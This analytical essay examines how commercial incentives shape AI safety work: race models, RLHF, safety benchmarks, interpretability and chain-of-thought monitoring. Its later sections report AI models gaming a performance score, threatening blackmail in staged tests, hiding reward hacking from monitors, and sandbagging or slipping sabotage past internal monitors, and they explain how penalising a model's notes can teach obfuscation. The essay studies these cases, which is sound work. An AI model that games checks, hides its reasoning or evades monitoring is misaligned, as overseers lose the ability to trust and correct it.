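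A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If only one firm paces, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α. If both pace, each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's slowdown makes up for part of the loss. When the hazard of racing, suitably averaged over the race, is below the smaller of these two amounts, the firms can't sustain pacing. When it is above the larger, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, the firms may either pace or race.

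For example, the two amounts are 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½. In a case Fudenberg and Koh work through, with a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. Each firm would pace or race depending on which it expected the other to do.

This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, but the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that the payoffs don't fit. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the comparison, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. The middle range of hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the objection, but at low hazard the firms still race.

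Firms find it harder to hold back when they can hide their capabilities from each other. Companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, a firm that has stopped pacing can build a lead before its rival notices. At low hazard the lag makes no difference, because the firms race anyway, and at high enough hazard they can sustain pacing however long the lag is. In between, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the same α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, their formulas imply that the longest lag that still allows pacing is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

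Armstrong and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. But in their model, teams choose a level of safety once and can't respond to later events. A team that knows its rival is close may decide it can't be careful without falling behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same knowledge lets a firm respond to a breach, and the prospect of that response deters its rival from committing one. Companies watch and respond to each other over the years, so the later model seems closer to their situation.

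The models also differ on whether a worse disaster would slow anyone down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it wouldn't, because the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. In the small model above, raising d from 0 to 1 does slow firms down, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough hazard ends the race. The answer depends on whether a company believes its own speed changes the odds of disaster. If not, the size of the disaster gives it no reason to wait.

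### How well the assumptions hold

Much of the argument depends on safety and speed competing for the same resources. Computing power is scarce, so work on one project takes it from another. But reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model both safer and more capable, and a company in a race has good reason to fund research like that. The pressure falls on safety research that doesn't help the company go faster.

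Only some of these models examine how firms divide their research between safety and capability. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety progresses at the same rate whatever the firms do, and Gan fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety research. When Gan raises that share from 5 to 25 percent for every firm, the firms raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. That leaves no computing power for customers, which the firms accept only because Gan leaves revenue from customers out of their payoff. A real company couldn't do this for long. Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer better support for the claim that rivalry shifts research away from safety, because the firms in their models choose how careful to be.

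The prize for being first may also be smaller than in the models. In *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), the economist Jason Furman says being first will probably matter only in some areas. Suppose that in the three-firm example the winner took only half of V, and all three firms shared the other half equally as long as the system was safe. With d = 1, the share for speed would fall from 25 to about 17 percent. A company whose customers can easily switch to a later, better model has less reason to hurry, though its managers may still race if they overestimate the prize.

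Concern for reputation could instead lead rival companies to invest more in safety. In Tsoy's model, accidents cost businesses money, for example by damaging their reputation, and competition generally raises investment in safety. The race models mostly leave out this cost. In Fudenberg and Koh's, profit before a disaster depends only on the two firms' capabilities. Both kinds of model can be right, but about different harms. Rivalry may well increase research on errors that customers notice, while the race argument is stronger for rare catastrophes.

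These papers all infer how firms behave from assumptions about what they want. None measures whether a real company spent less on safety when a rival came closer. The closest thing to a test is the release of ChatGPT, which suddenly gave Google and Meta a stronger competitor. The reorganisations that followed fit the race argument, but the accounts of them include no figures for safety research before and after.

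## Safety research that also sells

A good deal of safety research has made AI products easier to sell, although most models of an AI race treat safety as something that slows a company down. If most safety research had this effect, companies would have a commercial reason to do it, and the claim that profit draws research away from safety would be much weaker.

### How a safety method became part of the product

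Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best example. Developers often train an AI system by giving it a reward, a number that rises as the system does better. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody knows how to write a formula for a goal like being helpful and honest, and a system trained on a crude formula may earn a high reward by doing something its developers didn't want.

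*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described a way to train on people's judgments instead. Its co-authors included Jan Leike, who later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The method works in a loop:

1. The system makes several attempts at a task.
2. A person compares two attempts and picks the better one.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict such choices.
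4. The system trains to earn a high score from the reward model, and people compare its new attempts.

The reward model gives each attempt a score r. The predicted chance that a person will prefer attempt A to attempt B is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. The five thousand human judgments took about five hours, which would cost roughly $36 at the American minimum wage.

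Language models had a similar problem. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because text on the internet often continues that way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions. They trained it on examples of good answers, had people compare its outputs, and then trained it toward the outputs people preferred. They presented this as alignment, meaning that the model would do what its user intended.

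The training prompts came from people using OpenAI's API Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models, so the researchers aligned the model with the kind of request its users made. The InstructGPT models had the same architecture as GPT-3, but human raters found that their answers were more appropriate and followed explicit constraints more reliably. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT later that year.

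RLHF, a method for conveying human goals to a machine, became part of what made chatbots worth paying for. But the 2017 work appeared when OpenAI was still a non-profit with nothing to sell, so commercial demand better explains why RLHF spread so widely than why anyone developed it.

The aim also shifted a little. People reward answers they like, which can teach a model to flatter them, and they can't reliably judge answers they don't understand. Ren and colleagues set out the argument that alignment has in practice become "business alignment", because the preferences that developers train on mostly concern tasks such as summarising and completing code. A model can be excellent at those tasks and still be dangerous.

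### What three companies published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) looks for the same pattern across safety research as a whole. It covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. It places each paper in a single category, then considers three incentives for a company to work on that category: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and a more useful product.

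| Category | Papers | Share | Likely effect on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Much more helpful models |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Use in higher-stakes settings, sometimes with lower peak performance |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Possible lessons in making models more capable |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Possible loss of capability and economic value |
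| Honesty | 3 | 4% | More dependable answers |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Little benefit to current systems |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% | Mainly wider deployment, because of lower risk |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Little benefit |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Agents that work together better |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | Mainly wider deployment, even of misaligned models |

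The other 19 papers were on interpretability. The table broadly fits the idea that companies prefer safety research that improves their products. Human feedback has by far the most papers and the clearest commercial benefit, while limits on power-seeking have few papers and could make products worse.

Honesty doesn't fit this pattern so well. Delaney and colleagues think it would be extremely valuable to companies, yet they found only three papers on it. They suggest that some of the methods are still too theoretical to attract most companies. If so, how soon research makes money matters as well as how much it makes. Companies may also have kept some of this work private, since a technique that makes a model both safer and more capable is worth hiding from competitors. A count of published papers could therefore understate the safety research that sells best.

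Delaney and colleagues also judged the incentives by reasoning about what each category would do for a company. They didn't measure its effect on sales or ask managers why they funded it, and they deliberately left out the values of staff and leaders. Their results are therefore consistent with the profit explanation, but the table might look similar if researchers simply preferred problems they could make quick progress on.

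### Where safety and sales part ways

Human feedback research includes both RLHF, which developers can use immediately, and ideas that may need years of work. In debate, one of the longer-term ideas, two copies of an AI system criticise each other's arguments and a human judge decides between them. Researchers hope that people could then supervise systems that know more than they do. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that were ready to use. A large share of papers on human feedback therefore doesn't mean that companies are putting equal effort into supervising much more capable systems.

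Robustness research has a broader commercial case. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users, and nobody will buy a surgical robot that fails whenever something unusual happens. A company may accept slightly worse average performance for fewer bad failures. On robustness, the developer, the customer and often the public want much the same thing.

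A company wants safety evaluations it can show to customers and regulators, but it also wants its model to pass them. Delaney and colleagues warn that this can lead companies to design tests that look rigorous but are fairly easy. Paying an outside organisation to write the tests only partly helps, since companies may prefer organisations that write easier ones. Commercial demand could therefore produce plenty of evaluation research whose tests are too easy.

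The conflict is most direct for power-seeking. An AI system that manages a supply chain has to make complicated plans and keep pursuing a goal when something gets in its way. Some researchers fear that a much more capable system with those traits would acquire money or influence, or resist being switched off, because doing so would help with almost any goal. Limiting the traits could reduce the danger but also make the system worse at managing a supply chain. The danger is mostly in the future, so working on it now does little for a company's reputation. The threat of being sued after a serious accident might give companies some reason to work on it, but customers who want a more independent agent give them a reason not to limit these traits.

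### A forecast of what companies would neglect

Delaney and colleagues tentatively expected companies to do more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. They doubted that incentives would shift much toward model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, which together accounted for three of the 80 papers.

A model organism is an AI model that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as a tendency to deceive, so they can study it and test remedies. Such research may alarm the public or encourage new rules. It could also make a company easier to sue by showing that it knew of a danger. Delaney and colleagues allowed for an exception at Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered the approach, and Anthropic did continue the work. In 2025, for example, its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and had other teams try to find out what it was. That suggests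 an influence outside the three incentives, perhaps the values that the analysis left out.

The count of zero for multi-agent safety, which concerns harm from AI systems interacting with one another, was partly due to how the search was done. DeepMind had already published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI agents, but the count excluded papers like it because of their titles, their first authors' employers or the lack of a link on the company's website. Companies also have mixed incentives to do this research. Those that sell agents need them to deal sensibly with other agents, but when several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear whom to blame.

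Safety by design would replace today's methods of building AI with ones that allow stronger guarantees, such as mathematical proof that the risk is below some threshold. Companies have little reason to abandon methods that are working commercially. But ARIA, a British government research agency, has put £59 million into one version of the idea, so a subject that companies neglect may still be funded by others.

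The count stops in July 2024, so it is a poor guide to what companies study today. Someone could test the whole forecast by counting later papers under the same rules, with a better search for multi-agent research. The rule of one category per paper would still make some papers hard to classify. For example, an experiment in which a model tries to rewrite its own reward could count as research on power-seeking or on model organisms.

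### When a safety score measures capability

Even when companies publish safety results, those results may reflect capability research. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. As described earlier, around half of the safety benchmarks they examined tracked general capability closely.

Ren and colleagues' capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and they counted anything under 40 percent as low. For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two common tests of whether a model gives answers people prefer, correlated with capability at 78.7 and 62.1 percent. These tests measure more or less what RLHF tries to improve, so a rising score means that a company's model has become more popular,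 but not necessarily safer.

The choice of formula can produce the same confusion. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence c and is right with frequency p, it equals

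(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that assigns its answers 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that assigns 80 percent and is right 90 percent of the time is less well calibrated, but its score is much lower, and so better, at 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Among the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, accuracy had a 95.5 percent correlation with performance on the Brier score but only 20.1 percent with a measure based on the first term alone.

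Other safety problems did not shrink as models became more capable. On three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the correlations with capability ranged from −28 to −43 percent. A company that wants to stop jailbreaks has to work on them separately from improving capability.

In the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), one reader objected that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, so capability and safety scores could correlate even if capability did nothing for safety. A co-author agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and benchmarks and don't establish a cause. Another reader pointed out that a high correlation matters little if the safety score barely changes between models. If the weakest model scores 60 and the strongest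 62, a safety technique that lifts a model to 80 will still stand out. The co-author largely accepted this too. Both objections identify fair limits on the method, but a higher score alone still doesn't show that a company has done safety work.

More recent tests support part of the finding. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. On some safety topics, including ethics and bias, benchmark results correlated more closely with results on capability benchmarks than with results on other benchmarks for the same topic. The overall patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

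One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that just reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

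Refusal was an exception. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones, and this trade-off was largely distinct from general capability. Companies train models to refuse even though refusals annoy customers and don't make a model more capable. Some corporate safety work therefore can't be capability research presented as safety research. Reputation and regulation are more plausible reasons for it.

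Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models quite differently. They caution that this may be because a property such as bias has several aspects, not because the tests are bad. Either way, a single "safety score" could mean many different things.

A safety problem can be important even if it correlates with capability. If better models make fewer dangerous mistakes, companies will reduce those mistakes while pursuing revenue, and the public will benefit. adamk and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability won't solve. The objection that safety sells is strongest for the problems that least need separate funding, because capability research would reduce them anyway.

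### What a customer can choose

Some people argue that safety should become an industry of its own. They point to cybersecurity, where expensive breaches created a market for firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. A safety company with paying customers would depend less on a few donors and soon learn whether anyone wanted its product.

Recent scandals only partly support the idea that safety sells. Character.AI, which runs a chatbot service popular with teenagers, added safety features after families sued it over suicides. xAI restricted the image tools of its chatbot Grok in early 2026 after users made sexualised pictures of real people, including children, and officials began to investigate. These safety failures hurt both companies, but the pressure came largely from courts, officials and public anger rather than from customers paying more for a safer model.

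Business customers have a more direct interest in security. A company that lets an AI agent read its email could lose money through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message and the agent follows them. A developer that prevents this protects its customer and can reasonably charge for it. That customer has less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help users harm other people.

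Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested both kinds of protection on models released in 2024 and 2025. InjecAgent measures resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Here are four of the 18 models, with scores from 0 to 1 and higher meaning safer:

| Model | Resists prompt injection | Avoids completing harmful tasks |
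|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| o3-mini | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.89 |

Across all 18 models, the published scores give a rank correlation of about −0.24 between the two columns. With so few models this could easily be chance, and Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark. But there is no sign that a customer who picks the model most resistant to prompt injection will also get one that protects outsiders. The AgentHarm score also doesn't separate refusal from failure, so Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, may look safe partly because it can't finish the harmful tasks.

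A customer could also be misled by a headline number. Another benchmark in the same study, R-Judge, asks a model to say whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. Its main measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so a program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them and is right 52.7 percent of the time. Its F1 score is

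2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than that, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones. A customer who ranked the models by F1 would place these five below a program with no judgment.

Most benchmarks also don't measure how much harm a customer should expect. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity. The paper suggests estimating exposure to harm by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (97.8 percent) and those involving hate or toxicity (95.1 percent). But requests involving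 hate or toxicity are more common in real conversations, so the estimated exposure was about 7 per 100,000 queries, compared with 1 per 100,000 for self-harm.

Yu and colleagues also found that 81 percent of the benchmarks tested only for known risks, using problems chosen in advance, while just two of the 210 looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Customers are similarly limited to the risks they know about. A bank can require protection against prompt injection because it knows what prompt injection is and roughly what an attack would cost, but it can't write a contract for a fault that nobody has discovered. Research that might discover such a fault therefore needs another source of funding.

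## Interpretability and accuracy: whether understanding pays

Interpretability research might uncover faults that nobody had thought to test for. But "interpretability" covers three different activities, and companies have different reasons to pay for each.

Some researchers build readable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, such as a points table that a doctor uses to estimate a patient's risk. Others leave a complicated model as it is and explain it afterwards, usually with a simpler model that imitates it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers inside a large network represent and how the network computes with them.

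### A criminal-risk score and three rules

The clearest argument that profit works against understanding concerns readable models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, looks at decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. She objects to the use of black boxes, meaning models that are either too complicated to follow or secret. Her reasoning runs as follows:

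1. When the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past crimes, a readable model is usually about as accurate as a complicated one.
2. An explanation added afterwards is a poor substitute, because it can't match the complicated model everywhere.
3. A company can charge for the predictions of a secret model, but hardly for a model that anyone can copy.
4. The company doesn't bear the cost of its wrong predictions.

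She concludes that companies will keep selling black-box models for decisions that interpretable models could make equally well, and she thinks only policy can counter the profit motive.

Rudin supports the accuracy premise partly with her own work. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Accuracy improved more when she used readable models to find and correct problems in the data.

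Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. She compares it with a short list of rules that a program called CORELS derived from data on Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
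- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the amount of accuracy the user would give up to have one rule fewer. Suppose λ is 0.01 and a list of three rules gets 34 percent of cases wrong. Its value is 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. If a fourth rule cut the errors to 33.5 percent, the value would rise to 0.375, and the program would leave the rule out.

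| | COMPAS | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More than 130 | Age, prior offences, sex |
| Who can read it | Only its owner | Anyone |
| Price | Software licence | Free |
| Error rates in Broward County | Similar to the rule list's | Similar to COMPAS's |
| Chance of a typing error on a form | About 73% | About 3% |

If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, as assumed in the last row, the chance of at least one mistake among 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 percent. Some of those mistakes could affect whether a person gets bail. The comparison shows that the courts gained no accuracy from the longer and more expensive method, but it doesn't show that either method predicts well.

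COMPAS also illustrates the trouble with explanations added afterwards. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the score with a simple model that used race, and then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race, except insofar as race correlates with age and criminal history. An approximation can reach the same predictions by a different route, so a close match doesn't show how the original works. The match is also never perfect. An explanation that matches the model 90 percent of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the reader can't tell which one. But a company can offer such explanations while keeping its model secret, which probably makes them the easiest kind of interpretability to sell.

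The profit premise is an extreme case of Arrow's problem with selling information, because a court that has read the three rules has no reason to pay for them again. Rudin points out that a prisoner could spend extra years in jail because of a typing error, while the company that built the score is unaffected.

### Objections to Rudin's argument

Readable models may be rare because of a shortage of skill rather than the pursuit of profit. Rudin herself says that finding a good one is computationally hard, that a subject expert has to decide what counts as readable, and that many organisations have no analyst with the training. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning don't try to build a readable model. Those people include many with nothing to sell.

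Defenders of secrecy also say that people would game a published score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward honest improvement, so that people raise their credit score by becoming more creditworthy. Gaming is a small concern for the rule list anyway, since nobody can change their age or erase their past offences.

A harder objection is that some models wouldn't exist without the profits from secrecy. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used a secret model from the company BreezoMeter, which rated the air as good when several other models rated it as dangerous. Rudin suggests that BreezoMeter might never have built the model if transparency had been required. Little would have been lost, because the government published a reliable index for free. But she accepts that a ban applied too broadly could keep companies out of areas where machine learning would help.

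The accuracy premise also has limits. Rudin grants that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, has a big advantage on images, though she thinks researchers can make such models partly readable without losing accuracy. She says she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. But she develops readable models for a living. Her experience is also mostly with tabular data, so it is better evidence about bail and credit than about language.

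COMPAS is opaque more for commercial reasons than because of scientific difficulty. Experts designed the score without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could understand it if the owner published it. But the courts also chose to pay for it when nobody had shown it to be more accurate than free alternatives. Defendants have the most to gain from a readable score, but they aren't the customers.

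### What a company gains from looking inside a large model

No short list of rules can hold a conversation or write software. So understanding a language model requires studying the network that training produced, which is much harder than publishing a formula.

Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes the main obstacle. Early researchers hoped that each neuron, one of the network's small computing units, would represent a single concept. They did find some neurons like this, such as one in an image model that responded to cars, but most neurons in language models respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. This jumbling, called superposition, lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons.

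Researchers try to undo it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long dictionary of patterns. It rewrites the list of numbers x that the model computes at some point as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a pattern in the dictionary, each f is how strongly the pattern is present, and nearly all the f's are zero. With luck, each pattern corresponds to a concept people recognise. Anthropic found more than 30 million such patterns, or features, in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be 3 percent of them.

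Researchers can then trace how features affect one another. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model activates a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, then one for Austin. Anthropic had found only a small number of these chains, mostly by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

Interpretability research is slow and expensive, and it has no obvious customer. Delaney and colleagues judged its effect on a company's reputation to be weak, because few customers would notice any progress, although good results may help with hiring. They thought regulation could either encourage or discourage the work. Several governments were considering rules that would require explanations for some automated decisions, and a company that understood its models would find these rules easier to meet. But a company might fear that better tools would bring stricter rules sooner.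 The benefit to the product was indirect. Engineers who understand a model should find it easier to improve, but nobody can say in advance which improvements will follow.

Delaney and colleagues put 19 of their 80 papers, or 24 percent, in this category, second only to human feedback, although that analysis would lead one to expect little such research from companies. They suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do, since Anthropic wrote "12 out of the 17 papers". The 17 conflicts with the 19 they give elsewhere, and may be left over from an earlier version that they corrected because it wrongly omitted some papers. If 12 is still right, Anthropic wrote 63 percent of the 19, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI published the other seven between them in two and a half years.

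Interpretability may also make up a larger share of published papers than of the research companies actually do. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability research is relatively safe to publish, whereas a paper on defences against attack can help attackers.

The history in Amodei's essay supports the explanation from values, because the research moved with one researcher from company to company. Chris Olah, who was among the first to study networks in this way systematically, did so at Google, then at OpenAI, and then at Anthropic, which he co-founded with Amodei and others. Commerce still had some influence, since each company had to agree to pay for the work.

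Amodei also makes a more direct commercial case than Delaney and colleagues found. He writes that banks and operators of safety-critical systems hold back from using AI because they can't set limits on its errors, and that the law bars opaque models from some decisions, such as mortgage assessments. Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations, and he told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more in it themselves. But a mortgage application is largely a table of meaningful numbers, and for such data Rudin would recommend a readable model instead of a large network. The market Amodei describes may therefore be smaller than it looks, at least for decisions that rest on a few known facts.

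According to the essay, Anthropic was also investing in start-ups that work on interpretability. This suggests that someone expects other companies to pay for understanding their models. But an AI company may back a start-up for the same reasons of principle that led it to do the research itself, so sales to customers with no interest in safety research would be much better evidence that understanding pays.

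### Google DeepMind and Anthropic choose differently

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team gave scientific reasons and published the experiments behind them. A month later Amodei published his essay calling for more work on interpretability. Given DeepMind's reasons, this contrast does not by itself show that DeepMind acted on commercial motives while Anthropic acted on principle.

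Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the method could do anything useful that simpler tools couldn't. The task was to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. The simpler tool was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model and flags a request when the sum is high enough.

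The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector based on a single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. One based on about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the new material. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The method had one success. It revealed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets. A detector could have used these differences without learning anything about harm. The team fixed the data, which also helped the linear probe.

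A detector that uses 20 recognisable features is easier to read than a weighted sum of thousands of numbers with no individual meaning, but in these results it was less accurate. This suggests that, at least with current tools, the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy that Rudin called a myth can be real for large networks. It doesn't contradict her claim, which was about data whose columns already mean something.

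Smith and colleagues said their own results wouldn't have been enough to change course, but several other groups had also found the method disappointing at related tasks. They doubted that a model contains a single set of "true concepts" to be found, and thought the field had probably put too much into the method, though they expected it to remain useful for tracking down odd failures. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and argues that the whole attempt to reverse-engineer networks rests on a mistaken assumption.

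Scientific difficulty therefore explains DeepMind's decision fairly well. The company also had a commercial reason to welcome the result, since linear probes are cheap and could monitor a product straight away. But the team said it would move to other interpretability research, including work on models that deceive. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Nanda's team at DeepMind later gave up the aim of understanding models completely and chose problems where it could check its progress on today's models. A manager who wanted quick returns might have asked for the same change, but the team tied its tests to safety goals, and a method that fails every practical test is hard to defend on any grounds.

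Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises a longer paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, on internal patterns that a model can put into words. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. They could then list which words' patterns were active at each stage of processing, including words that never appeared in the output.

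Such a list might only reflect decisions that the network makes elsewhere, so the researchers also edited the patterns. Given the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model activated the pattern for "spider" and answered 8. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

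Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the file that recorded the score instead. The pattern for "manipulation" was active while it wrote the false values. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read staged emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive, but it didn't do so. The patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active. When researchers switched those patterns off, the model threatened blackmail in some runs, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising a test.

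A company that wanted only to advertise its model would probably not publish that result. Anthropic also released code for the method, so its rivals can use it for free. Both facts fit a motive based on values better than one based only on revenue, although finding a fault before release also protects sales. The method still has considerable scientific limits. The patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and Anthropic calls the method "an imperfect tool". Amodei's goal for 2027 was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model.

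### Reasoning that people can read

The chain of thought, the working notes that people or other programs can monitor, is the most useful view into current models, and it came as a by-product of making them more capable. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, regards it as luck that monitoring works and gives two reasons why it does. The design of these networks forces them to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and models have trouble leaving information out of their notes even when told to.

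Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They had the older GPT-4o read the notes of the more capable o3-mini for signs that it was cheating on programming tasks. Reading the notes could be far more effective than watching only what o3-mini did.

The risk in the title comes from using the model's notes in training. Suppose a model gets a reward of 10 when its program passes a task's tests. An honest attempt passes 30 percent of the time, for an average reward of 3, while cheating always passes and gets 10. The developer now subtracts 8 whenever the notes mention cheating. Cheating openly now gets 2, less than the honest average, but cheating without mentioning it still gets 10. Training pushes the model toward the highest reward, so the penalty may remove the evidence of cheating without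 stopping it.

This can happen by accident. OpenAI disclosed that in some training for recent models, the programs that assigned rewards could see the notes. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. Neither profit nor any scientific obstacle would explain such a mistake.

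*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and urged frontier companies to consider how their design decisions would affect it. Some of those decisions cost money. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. But the smaller model needs more computing power to answer each question, which the researchers called a "monitorability tax". If a company answers 10 million questions a day at a cost of one cent each, and the tax is 20 percent, it spends an extra $20,000 a day on readable reasoning while its customers see the same answers.

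The performance a company gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable could become much larger. OpenAI used a design called recurrent depth, or looped Transformers, for part of its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, explains that such a network passes its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times without producing any text in between. He cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. A company that declined savings of that size would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy by training their own models on it, which gives companies a second good commercial reason to build models that write out less of their reasoning.

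Astra did turn out to be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model has more control over its notes than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in them. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI's earlier *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had treated the lack of such control as reassuring.

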